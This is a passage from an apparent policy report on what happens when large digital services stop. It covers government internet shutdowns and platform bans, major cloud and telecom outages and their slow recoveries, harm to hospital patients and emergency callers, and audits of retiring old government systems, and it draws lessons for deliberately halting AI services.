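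It is less clear whether the blackouts achieved their aims. The January protests ended, but the security forces had killed thousands of people and detained tens of thousands, so the protests might have ended even without a blackout. During the war, the government said it needed the blackout for security. First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref has since argued that routine filtering makes Iran less secure, because so many people use VPNs to get around it.

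### Russia's lists of approved services

Russia has tried to make frequent shutdowns bearable by keeping selected services running. Since May 2025 it has regularly cut mobile internet across the country, officially because Ukrainian drones use phone masts to navigate. Access Now doubts this explanation, since drones do not strictly need mobile internet and many cuts were in areas without drone attacks. In September 2025 the government introduced a register of "socially significant services" that operators should keep available during a shutdown, including state media, the social network VK and the state messaging app Max.

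The register is meant to be a fallback for the whole country, but it also gives the state power over any business that needs to be on it. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) reports that the FSB security service told several large banks to install equipment for intercepting communications. Banks that failed to comply were left off the register, so their apps would stop working whenever the mobile internet did.

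The lists have not prevented disruption. A shutdown in Moscow in March 2026 lasted 19 days. *Kremlin Tests Out Its 'Nuclear Option' for the Internet in Russia* (Zair-Bek, 2026) describes couriers unable to work and useless card terminals in shops and cafes. During the cuts around the Victory Day holiday that May, people reported that even approved sites would not load. One possible reason is that approved sites need maps, payments or log-in checks from servers that are not on the list.

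Unapproved services have also got through. According to Meduza (2026), the ministry that runs the lists was trying in August to stop other organisations from using approved internet addresses. One of Meduza's sources described registering as an online shop and later using the address for a VPN. A strict list lets fewer unapproved services through, but it also breaks more of the services that people are supposed to have.

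Russia's emergency restrictions on mobile internet have become routine. In July 2026, only 30.5% of mobile sessions in the region around Moscow ran without restrictions, according to monitoring data in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent* (Aris, 2026). A law passed in February allows the FSB to order shutdowns once the president has issued a decree. Zair-Bek thinks the Kremlin would still rather tighten control without seriously harming the economy, and would rely fully on lists of approved sites only if its survival were threatened.

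### Platform bans in Nepal and the United States

Blocking an app should be easier than cutting off a country, because banks and hospitals can keep working online. On 4 September 2025, Nepal's government ordered a block on 26 platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, after they missed a deadline to register with it. TikTok had registered and stayed available. Young people already angry about corruption and the wealth of politicians' children used TikTok and VPNs to organise.

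On 8 September police fired on protesters in Kathmandu, and at least 19 people died that day. The government lifted the ban that night. The prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned the next day as crowds set fire to parliament. More than 70 people died in total. The ban gave people with many different complaints a reason to protest at the same time, and they kept protesting after the government lifted it. But the ban was not the only cause of the uprising, and the killings probably did more to bring down the government.

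The United States had much more time to prepare. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until 19 January 2025 to sell the American app. After that date, app stores and hosting companies could be fined up to $5,000 per user for carrying it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January. TikTok, which had about 170 million American users, shut itself down the following night.

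TikTok was back within about 14 hours, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. On taking office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, and then extended the delay several times. Apple and Google returned the app to their stores in February, and most users carried on as before. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over the American app, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20%.

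Nepal carried out its ban but abandoned it in the face of unrest, whereas the United States had a law, a court victory and the companies' cooperation, but no president willing to enforce the ban. The law still had some effect, since ByteDance might never have given up control without it. The American case is the closer precedent for AI because the law applied to the companies that distribute and host an app, and a similar law could apply to the app stores and cloud companies that carry an AI model. It would also depend on someone being willing to take a popular service away from its users.

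### Whether shutdowns reduce protest

Governments usually justify shutting down the internet during protests as a way to keep order. This is plausible because people use phones to organise and spread rumours, and Adhya's study of Indian riots offers some support. But losing the internet can also bring people onto the streets, and the main studies of actual shutdowns provide little evidence that they keep order.

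*Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (Navid Hassanpour, 2014) compared the spread of protests in Cairo before and after Egypt's internet shutdown on 28 January 2011. Hassanpour found that the protests spread to more parts of the city after the shutdown, which made them harder to police. Hassanpour argued that the shutdown angered people who had taken little interest until then, sent others outside to find out what was happening, and left local groups to organise for themselves. The paper also used a mathematical model in which people join a protest once enough of those around them have joined. In the model, a fully connected network can sometimes hold a protest back, because cautious people see how many others are staying at home.

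This evidence comes from one city and one shutdown. Organisers had already called for large marches after midday prayers on Friday 28 January. The protests would probably have grown and spread that day even with the internet on, so the study cannot show how much the shutdown added to them.

*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Jan Rydzak, 2019) compared daily records of protests and shutdowns across India's states in 2016, looking separately at peaceful and violent protest. Shutdowns were associated with more violence, which tended to grow with each day that the internet stayed off. Their effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak argues that a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot, so people who cannot communicate may turn to violence. *Dissent Does Not Die in Darkness* (Rydzak, Moses Karanja and Nicholas Opiyo, 2020), a later study of African countries, found that protests often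 continued through shutdowns, with no consistent effect on their size or frequency.

The Indian study covers far more shutdowns than Hassanpour's, but it has a similar weakness. Officials tend to cut the internet when they expect trouble, so violence might have risen on those days anyway. Daily records help by showing what happened just before each cut, but they don't show what the police already knew. Exam shutdowns could provide a better test because authorities plan them around the exam timetable. Researchers could compare protests on those days with protests on similar days when the internet stayed on.

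## How large outages spread and why restarting is slow

Governments seldom explain how they cut off a network, but when a cloud company or phone network fails by accident, the operator often publishes a detailed account, sometimes because a regulator wants one. These accounts are the best record of what happens inside a large system as it stops and restarts. They rely heavily on information from the organisations that made the mistakes, so they cover technical causes better than harm to customers. In several of the largest recent outages, engineers fixed the original fault long before all users got their service back.

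### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and software to other firms from groups of data centres that it calls regions. Its most popular region is in Northern Virginia, according to InfoQ (2025). Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, computers there could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service that many firms and much of AWS itself rely on.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains how this happened. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The addresses change constantly, so AWS uses software to update them. One program writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, in separate locations, each pick up the latest plan and apply it.

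That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, another copy had applied a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its older one. The faster copy then ran a routine clean-up of outdated plans, which deleted the one now in use. This emptied DynamoDB's address record and left the software unable to apply any more plans, so engineers had to step in. AWS ran three copies to survive the loss of one, but this fault could only happen with more than one copy.

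Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes. They restored the addresses at 2:25 am, and customers could connect again by 2:40, just under three hours after the failure began. But the whole outage lasted about 14 and a half hours, until 2:20 pm, because other services had failed in the meantime.

The most important of these was EC2, which rents out virtual servers. AWS manages the physical machines behind them through "leases", which a control program has to renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Existing virtual servers kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

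When DynamoDB came back, the control program tried to renew the expired leases across the whole region. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 am they began limiting new work and restarting some of the control machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 am every physical machine had a lease again.

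New servers then started without working network connections because hours of delayed changes to network settings had not yet been applied. The backlog also disrupted the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers and remove any that seem unhealthy. They kept removing servers and putting them back as health checks alternately failed and succeeded. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which then took working capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36, and the backlog cleared at 10:36.

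AWS gradually lifted its limits on new servers, finishing at 1:50 pm. Some customers of Redshift, its data analysis service, had to wait until 4:05 the next morning, more than 28 hours after the outage began. As of July 2026, this outage was the latest entry on AWS's public list of major incidents.

### How hidden dependencies come to light

The outage also affected customers far from Virginia. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers in every AWS region could not run queries using one common type of account. This happened because of what AWS describes as a defect: Redshift looked up these customers' user groups in Northern Virginia, even if they were using another region.

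AWS had prepared its customer support site for a regional failure, and the site moved to another region as planned. But a system that supplied account details began returning invalid data, which locked out legitimate customers. AWS had designed the site to keep working if that system did not respond, but not if it returned invalid data. For nearly three hours, customers could not open a support case about the outage.

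People who had never heard of DynamoDB also lost services. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and few of its users would have had reason to know that it rents servers from Amazon.

A shared dependency can make a backup much less useful than it looks. Suppose a clinic uses two rival booking services, each of which is down for 1% of the year, or about 88 hours. If they fail independently, both should be down together for only 0.01% of the year, or about 53 minutes. But if half of each service's downtime comes from outages of a cloud database they share, both will be down together for about 44 hours, 50 times as long. Because the clinic deals with two separate companies, it might not learn about the shared database until both services failed at once.

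AWS customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies, although updates to and from Virginia lagged. InfoQ reports that the outage restarted arguments about whether firms should run in several regions or leave the public cloud. Running in several regions would not have helped Redshift users outside Virginia whose service still depended on it. AI products can have the same weakness, because two rival note-taking tools in a hospital may send their work to the same model.

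### The rush of returning requests

Restarting is slow partly because demand builds up during an outage. Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a minute and normally receives 800. If it fails for an hour and everyone tries again when it restarts, it faces a backlog of 48,000 requests. It can handle only 200 requests a minute beyond its normal traffic, so it needs four hours to catch up.

time to catch up = length of outage × normal load ÷ (capacity − normal load)

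If the normal load were 900 requests a minute instead of 800, catching up would take nine hours. Running a service close to its limit saves money on ordinary days but makes recovery from an outage slower.

This example assumes that people keep waiting. Suppose instead that each request expires after ten minutes and the user's software sends a new one. The service answers 10,000 requests in the first ten minutes. After that, every request it takes from the front of the queue has already expired, while replacements keep joining the back, so the service works at full capacity without helping anyone. AWS's lease system failed in much the same way and needed a similar remedy, which was to empty the queue and then let in only as much work as the system could finish.

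In an early case in September 2010, Facebook was down for about two and a half hours. According to Facebook (2010), an automated program for correcting invalid settings did much more damage than it repaired, because the central copy it used for corrections was also invalid. This caused a flood of database queries that kept triggering more queries, and staff had to turn off the whole site to stop it.

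Anyone who orders an AI service to stop and later allows it back could face the same rush of requests. The rush might be worse than with human users, because software that calls a model can retry automatically around the clock. Some users would have moved to another model by then, which would reduce the number of requests.

### Repairing machines one at a time

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update used 21 inputs, but the software on the computers supplied only 20, and the mismatch made Windows crash. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, including some at hospitals and airlines.

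CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not repair the computers that had already crashed. The software loads as Windows starts, so many machines crashed again before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start them in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often after typing a long key to unlock an encrypted disk. A firm with thousands of computers in hundreds of branches had to send people to the branches or have them talk staff through the steps by phone.

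CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with restoring many systems within hours. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connecting to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before. That count includes all customers' Windows machines, even those that never crashed, so it does not measure the share of crashed machines that technicians had repaired. The number of connected machines also normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

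CrowdStrike has since promised to release such updates to one group of customers at a time, so that it can catch a fault before everyone has it, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* (2024). Withdrawing a hosted model would not normally stop anyone's computer from starting. But the CrowdStrike outage gives an idea of how much work it would take to remove an open-weight model from many separate machines, even if every owner were willing to help.

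### Losing the tools needed for the repair

Facebook's outage on 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance, when an engineer ran a command to measure spare capacity and it disconnected all of the company's data centres from one another. Facebook had a tool for blocking dangerous commands, but a bug stopped it from working. The servers that provide Facebook's addresses to the rest of the internet could then no longer reach the data centres. They were programmed to treat this as a sign of a bad connection and take themselves offline, so all of them did.

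Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went offline worldwide for more than six hours, according to the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres. Facebook (2021) reports that engineers could not reach the equipment remotely to repair it because both the normal network and the emergency one were down. Many of the internal tools for diagnosing faults had also failed because they relied on the same address system as the public sites.

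Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them. Most staff were working remotely, and a source told Krebs on Security (2021) that even those inside Facebook's buildings could not use the internal tools. Facebook considers the security worthwhile because it protects against attacks every day and rarely slows repairs.

Facebook's engineers brought services back gradually. Power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it deliberately takes a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never practised losing the network that connects all its data centres. The outage also affected other networks and slowed down parts of the internet, because phones and computers kept sending requests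 for the missing sites.

Rogers, a Canadian phone and internet company, made a similar mistake with worse results on 8 July 2022. The fullest account is *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), which the consultancy Xona Partners wrote for the Canadian regulator. Rogers was partway through a seven-stage network upgrade. It had first rated the work high-risk, but its system lowered the rating as each stage succeeded, so the sixth stage counted as low-risk and went ahead without laboratory tests. At 4:43 am staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the central routers. Within minutes the routers were overwhelmed and crashed.

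Rogers used the same central network for mobile phones, home internet and business connections. More than 12 million customers lost service in an outage that lasted about 26 hours. One of them was Interac, which handles debit card payments and money transfers for much of Canada, so many people who were not Rogers customers could not pay.

The network Rogers used to manage its equipment also ran over the central network, so engineers lost remote access to the routers and had to travel to them. They also struggled to talk to each other because most had Rogers phones, and the company had to send out competitors' SIM cards. They took about 14 hours to find the cause because they didn't have the error logs and several changes from the same night could have been responsible.

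After finding the cause of the outage, Rogers let phones back onto the network gradually, because it had learned from an outage in April 2021 that millions of phones trying to reconnect at once could overload it. It has since built a separate management network and given key staff backup phone connections, so that they can still work on a fault when the main network is down. An ordered shutdown of an AI system could run into the same problem if the people in charge needed that system, or anything that relied on it, to check the effects or reverse the decision.

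### The South Korean data centre fire

South Korea's longest government outage began at about 8:15 pm on 26 September 2025, in a data centre in Daejeon. Workers were moving lithium batteries out of a computer room to reduce the risk of fire, a risk managers had recognised after a fire at a private data centre in 2022. One of the batteries caught fire, and the room burned out.

Staff shut down the rest of the centre overnight because the cooling had failed. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan by the country's national AI strategy committee, records the order of the restart. Engineers repaired the cooling early on 28 September, started the network and security equipment before noon, and began bringing back government systems that evening. In mid-October, they were still cleaning dust off storage equipment on the floor that had burned.

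Officials first counted 647 lost systems, then raised the number to 709 after restoring the centre's management software, which held the full list. The public lost access to the main government services website and mobile identity cards, and bereaved families had trouble booking cremations, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

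Three days after the fire, officials expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 systems that had burned, as Lee (2025), in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*, reported. Restoring everything took more than three times as long:

| Date | Systems restored |
|---|---|
| 2 October 2025 | 110 of 647 |
| 17 October | 357 of 709 |
| 14 November | 693 of 709 |
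| 30 December | 709 of 709 |

Poor planning made the recovery slower. South Korea's state auditor found that the centre's 2025 emergency manual set no target times for recovery, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). Staff therefore started with the worst-damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four.

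Few systems had a working substitute. The newspaper Herald Business (2026) reports from the same audit that 237 systems kept their original data and backup in the same computer room. Of the 709 systems, 54 had a disaster recovery system, and staff managed to use only seven of these. None of the 96 burned systems had standby servers, according to a lawmaker's figures in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. In March 2024, one agency had asked for a standby copy of a top-priority system, but the centre refused because it had not yet decided its policy on such copies.

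The fire permanently destroyed 858 terabytes of officials' work files, Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery* reported that October. Officials kept the files in G-Drive, an online storage system that the centre had left out of its backups because the files were so large and varied.

Improvised fallbacks sometimes worked well. The disease control agency took urgent reports of infections by phone and had online forms ready for most other diseases within a day. Local health centres reported 3,913 cases through the forms, compared with 4,098 in the official records after the system returned. The forms covered only the essential facts, and the agency already had a hotline and staff in every region.

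The government now wants its most important systems to recover within an hour and plans to close the Daejeon centre, according to *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026). Under the AI strategy committee's plan, these systems would run in two places at once. This would protect them from another fire but also make them harder to stop on purpose.

### What the outages cost

AWS does not report how many customers its outage affected or how much they lost. Estimates for the other four outages measure such different things that comparing them directly would be misleading.

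| Outage | Estimate | Source of the estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $5.4 billion | Parametrix, an insurance firm | Direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft |
| Facebook, 2021 | $60–100 million | Code BGP, a network monitoring firm | Facebook's lost revenue |
| Rogers | C$150 million | Rogers | Credits to its customers |
| South Korea | 59.7 or 107 billion won | The data centre's operator | Buildings, equipment and clearing up, at market value or replacement cost |
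| South Korea | 351.1 billion won | Korean Association for Public Administration, for the state auditor | The above kinds of damage, plus lost data and the time of officials and citizens |

The Facebook figure appears in ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* (2021), which also puts the temporary fall in the company's market value at $47 billion. Share prices fall for many reasons, so that drop is a poor measure of what six hours offline cost. Facebook's lost revenue also excludes losses at small businesses that took orders through WhatsApp or Instagram.

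The auditor put the total damage from the Korean fire at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), roughly three to six times the operator's estimates. About 249 billion won of that is for indirect losses such as wasted time and missing files. These are the hardest to value, but leaving them out would suggest that an outage costs little more than the equipment it destroys. The government also approved 178 billion won in emergency spending on the recovery. Parliament then added 392 billion won to the next year's budget, more than the auditor's estimate of the entire damage, mainly for backup systems and moving out of Daejeon.

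### Why a deliberate stop would be different

Nobody had prepared for these outages. Before a deliberate stop, an operator can warn customers, finish queued work, copy important data and make sure that engineers have another way into the systems. An outage is therefore likely to do more harm than a stop of the same length with several weeks' notice. Outages are a better guide to the effects of a stop ordered to begin within hours.

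Everyone also wanted the service back. Rogers could get SIM cards from its competitors, CrowdStrike's customers worked through the night, and the South Korean cabinet released emergency money. After an ordered shutdown, many of the same people would look for ways around it, and engineers would have to keep the system off while customers demanded its return. Outages, including those of AI services on 3 September 2026, cannot show whether anyone would resist that pressure.

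Most outages end too soon to show what people would do if a service were off for several months. Customers tend to wait if they expect the service back tomorrow, but they have a reason to pay for a replacement if they expect it to stay off. Even the Korean government, which lost some systems for three months, was rebuilding them the whole time.

Drills are closer to a deliberate shutdown than accidental outages are, because the operator chooses to switch the system off. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs South Korea's nuclear plants, cuts the power to its own headquarters without warning to test whether its backup computers take over. An official there told the government's AI strategy committee that such drills depend on the determination of the organisation's head, because they interrupt real services. The committee's plan would require realistic drills at least once a year, but only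 for public bodies that already have a recovery system.

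## Harm to patients and emergency callers when systems stop

Most accounts of outages report hours offline or money lost. A few researchers and regulators have tried to measure harm to people, mainly in hospitals and on emergency phone lines. Such harm is hard to measure because records rarely show what would have happened to the same patient or caller if the system had kept running.

### American hospitals during the CrowdStrike outage

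When CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed Windows computers on 19 July 2024, a research team was already scanning American hospitals' networks from outside for signs of ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses those scans to estimate how many hospitals the update disrupted.

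The team ran two tests. In the first, they probed each hospital's internet addresses every three hours and counted how many responded. They classified a hospital as disrupted if that number differed from its average over the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations, which is more than it would usually vary by chance. In the second, they contacted the connections that let outside software exchange data with a hospital's electronic records every two and a half hours.

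Of the 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) showed a disruption. The address scans alone detected 460 of them, the records test alone detected 206, and both tests detected 93. The small overlap suggests that each test missed many disrupted hospitals, so there may be others that neither detected.

Four researchers then tried to identify what each of the 1,098 disrupted services did. They judged that 239 were directly involved in patient care, including systems for viewing records and scans and for monitoring babies during labour. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The rest, more than half, were services irrelevant to care, like donation pages, or ones the researchers could not identify. Most disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

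These figures do not count injured patients, because the team did not study what happened to patients. An address that does not respond suggests that a record system is down, but staff inside the building may still be able to use it. Services that run in the cloud or behind a firewall are harder to detect from outside. Some failures would also have happened on an ordinary day, but probably not many, since the records test found an average of six a day in the two weeks before the outage and 128 on the day itself.

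### Deaths during ransomware attacks

Ransomware attacks provide better evidence about deaths. Criminals impose them, so they fit none of the four kinds of halt, but hospital staff experience them much like an ordered stop with no notice. They also last longer than most outages. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike outage, reports that when an attack forces hospitals to use their procedures for working without computers, they rely on them for more than 24 days on average.

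It was not obvious beforehand that these attacks would kill anyone, because American hospitals often overtreat patients and losing some tests and scans might do little harm. An early draft of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, cites a study of heart patients admitted while many senior cardiologists were away at conferences. They received less intensive treatment but were no more likely to die.

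The draft covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The researchers matched the attacks to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. A hospital under attack can send its sickest new patients elsewhere, which would distort a simple comparison of death rates, so the researchers concentrated on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began.

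Those patients differ from the average in another way. Anyone still on a ward on a particular day is likely to be sicker than someone who arrived in the same few weeks and has already left. To allow for this, the researchers made the same comparison at hospitals in the same state that were too far away to receive the diverted patients:

effect = (death rate of patients present at the attack − death rate of patients whose stay had ended) at attacked hospitals − the same difference at comparison hospitals

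The published version, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026), appeared in an economics journal. Its appendix reports an estimated rise in the death rate of 1.27 percentage points, or about 13 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients already in hospital, with a range of uncertainty from about 4 to 21. The estimate is 14 extra deaths per 1,000 when the comparison group is instead hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later.

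This is a 34–38% increase over an average death rate of about 3.7%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). But at the comparison hospitals, the death rate was 2.8 percentage points higher among patients still on the wards than among those whose stay had ended, before any adjustment. Compared with the death rate such sick patients would normally face, the increase is probably closer to a fifth than a third.

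The finding is more credible because nothing the researchers measured about a hospital predicted when criminals would attack it, and adjusting for patients' age and illnesses barely changed the result. Excluding two attacks that each hit many hospitals at once weakens it. The main estimate falls only slightly, to 1.15 points, but its margin of error then just includes zero. The early draft reported a lower main estimate, 0.77 points, so the size of the effect depends partly on how the researchers analysed the data. The draft also reported no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, possibly because some of the additional patients who died in hospital would otherwise have died soon after going home.

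The attacks also reduced how much care hospitals could provide. Patient numbers fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. According to the draft, 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance, and Medicare revenue from outpatient scans fell by 44%. About as many clinicians were at work as usual, but they lacked the tools they needed.

Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients who would have gone to the attacked ones. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in those neighbouring hospitals. But for the nearest hospitals, the margin of error runs from about 9 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 9 more, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Its average across all Medicare patients could also hide harm to the few who need treatment within minutes. Tully and colleagues cite two studies that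 linked ransomware attacks to problems at neighbouring hospitals, one involving disruption in emergency departments and the other involving cardiac arrests.

Most of the disruptions at the 759 hospitals in the CrowdStrike study lasted only hours, and many affected services that patients would not miss, so it would be wrong to apply the ransomware death rate to those hospitals.

### Failed emergency calls in Australia

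On 8 November 2023 a nationwide outage at the Australian phone company Optus stopped many customers from reaching Triple Zero, the emergency number. Optus's chief executive told a parliamentary hearing that 228 emergency calls had failed and that the company had checked on the callers, who were all okay. Optus then found another 2,468 customers who had tried to get through, according to Information Age's *2,700 Triple Zero calls failed during Optus outage*, so the assurance to parliament had covered less than a tenth of the customers it eventually identified. The communications regulator, ACMA, later found that the outage had affected 2,145 people who tried to call Triple Zero and that Optus had failed to make 369 welfare checks (*Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage*, 2024).

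In a smaller failure on 18 September 2025, engineers preparing to upgrade a firewall closed a gateway that carried calls without first diverting the traffic. Ordinary calls soon went through by another route, but 455 of 605 emergency calls failed over about 14 hours, as James reports in *Early warnings not heeded in deadly triple-zero outage*.

In Australia, a phone whose own network cannot carry an emergency call should switch to any other network within reach. In this case, only 66 calls got through that way, while another 84 got through by a different route within Optus. Optus commissioned an independent review from the executive Kerry Schott. According to an account of the review published by TelSoc, an Australian telecoms society, Optus had shortened the timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying before it looks for an alternative, to help one model of phone reconnect after failed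 calls. The new setting was 10 seconds, compared with 150 to 600 at other companies, and seems to have made switching less reliable. Some phones also spent time searching for 3G networks that no longer existed.

Even a successful switch could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which callers heard only silence. Schott thought few people in an emergency would hold on that long.

Optus took 13 hours to understand the problem and then fixed it within minutes. It had been monitoring emergency calls as a national total, which hid a failure confined to a few states. Five customers rang to say they could not reach Triple Zero, but the call centre passed on none of their reports. Optus tested the emergency line only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 pm. Even then, it underestimated the damage. DITRDCSA, the federal department responsible for communications, says Optus first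 told it that up to 10 calls might have failed, and that the department learned the full extent only the next afternoon.

The number of deaths linked to the outage has fallen as investigators have learned more. Early reports counted four deaths, and the department counted three in October 2025. By December, police had told Optus that only two deaths were linked, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. Police thought the outage was unlikely to have contributed to the death of an eight-week-old baby because a relative had reached Triple Zero on another phone in the house, according to iTnews' *Optus' Triple Zero failure "unlikely" to have contributed to baby's death*. After an outage at Optus' rival Telstra in July 2026, police ruled out a link to a death that a senator had raised with them, according to The Nightly's *Telstra outage*.

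It is too early to say that the Optus outage caused two deaths. Coroners were still investigating the deaths in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. A coroner would have to consider whether help would have arrived in time to save each person if the call had connected. The regulator's court case may not settle this, because the 1,005 breaches that ACMA (2026) alleges concern Optus's duty to connect and carry emergency calls.

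### What helped people cope

The evidence is strongest for spare capacity nearby. Neighbouring hospitals could take extra patients because their own computers still worked, and the baby's relative got through because there was a second phone in the house. But spare capacity can run out. During an attack on the hospital chain CommonSpirit in 2022, emergency nurses in Silverdale, Washington, reportedly called 911 for help because they had more patients than they could care for.

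When computers are down, hospital staff can write notes and prescriptions by hand, but paper procedures cannot replace a CT scanner or a computer-controlled drug pump. Tully and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that hospitals are often poorly prepared to work without computers and that doing so increases the risk of medical errors.

Hospitals where staff have practised these procedures probably do better, but neither the CrowdStrike study nor the ransomware study recorded how well each hospital had prepared. The Optus failure shows that written instructions are not enough. One of Optus's crisis manuals ran to more than 40 pages, and Schott thought nobody would read it in a crisis. A month after the outage, ministers, officials and phone companies met to rehearse their response to another one, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect*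 (2025).

### How far this applies to medical AI

A ransomware attack can disable a hospital's patient records, scans, drug pumps and appointment systems all at once. A hospital that lost only its AI note-taking tool would still have all of these, so death rates from ransomware attacks are a poor guide to how much patients would be harmed. The main harm would probably come from doctors having less time for patients.

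The harm from switching off AI that helps with diagnosis depends largely on how well doctors work without it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after several Polish colonoscopy centres introduced AI, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients than before. This suggests that withdrawing AI could leave patients worse off than if the hospital had never adopted it. But the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so some other change between the periods may explain the drop. It also did not measure whether more patients went on to develop cancer.

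AI triage, which helps decide who needs care first, has more in common with emergency calls. A nurse can start assessing patients by hand straight away if the tool clearly shows that it is off, but if it keeps waiting for a remote model to respond, patients could lose time as the Optus callers who heard silence did. Suppliers can reduce this risk by limiting the wait to a short time and testing what happens when the model does not respond. The Optus timer shows why testing matters, since a setting meant to speed up retries seems to have stopped some calls from reaching another network.

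The findings about neighbouring hospitals come from attacks that left most of those hospitals working normally, so they may understate the harm from a halt that affects every hospital in a city at once. The CrowdStrike outage is closer to that situation, but the study of it contains no data on deaths.

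## What audits and inquiries say about retiring old systems

A planned retirement can give the owner of an old system months or years to find out who still uses it, unlike an outage or a ransomware attack. Auditors, regulators and official reviewers have examined many of these projects, often because something went wrong, so their reports are better evidence of why retirements fail than of how often they succeed. A common failure was to spend years on the replacement and much less time finding out who still needed the old system.

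### The US government's oldest systems

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, asked 24 large agencies to name the three old systems they most needed to replace (*Information Technology*, 2025). The agencies named 69 systems, and GAO scored each on 16 features, such as age, running costs and security. The 11 with the worst scores were 23 to 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run.

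Eight of the 11 systems used outdated programming languages such as COBOL, which fewer and fewer people know. Seven had known security weaknesses that the agencies could not fix without modernising the system. The hardware was often new. One 51-year-old tax system ran on six-month-old machines, because buying a computer is much easier than rewriting software that contains decades of tax rules.

GAO expects a replacement plan to give dates, describe the work and explain what will happen to the old system. Only three of the 11 systems had a plan that did all three. Six had incomplete plans, none of which fully explained what would happen to the old system, and two had no plan. Agencies had already started work on seven of the eight replacements that lacked a complete plan.

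An agency that doesn't plan how to retire an old system can end up paying for both that system and its replacement. By December 2023, the US Internal Revenue Service had chosen 107 old systems to retire but had no specific plan for shutting down 105 of them. At the Department of Education, delays in replacing its student aid systems kept one old system running longer than planned, at an estimated extra cost of at least $26.5 million.

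Progress is slow even on systems that auditors have singled out. Of the ten that GAO listed as most critical in 2019, agencies had replaced three by February 2025, and the health department did not expect to finish its replacement until 2035. Agencies did better on a longer list of 65 systems from the same year, completing 28. They had also reported at least 94 successful modernisations in the five years before that, according to GAO's *A Look at the Federal Government's Aging Computer Systems* (2019). The auditors deliberately chose the worst cases for the list of ten, so its success rate is weak evidence about ordinary systems.

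The health records system for American military veterans has been one of the hardest to retire. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise it over two decades and began a fourth in 2017. The department had moved five medical centres to the new system by 2022, but paused the work in April 2023 because clinicians and veterans said the new system was not meeting expectations. It could pause because the other hospitals still had the old system. The department has since resumed the work, but by August 2026 it had not fully carried out 14 of the auditors' 18 recommendations, according to GAO (2026).

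Nobody knows how many old systems the federal government has. For nearly a decade, GAO has unsuccessfully asked the White House budget office to make agencies identify the ones that need replacing. A bill introduced in the House in April 2026 would require an inventory of every old system in use, according to CGI's *Modernizing federal enterprise* (2026), a page by a technology contractor that could gain from the work.

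### Britain's analogue telephone network

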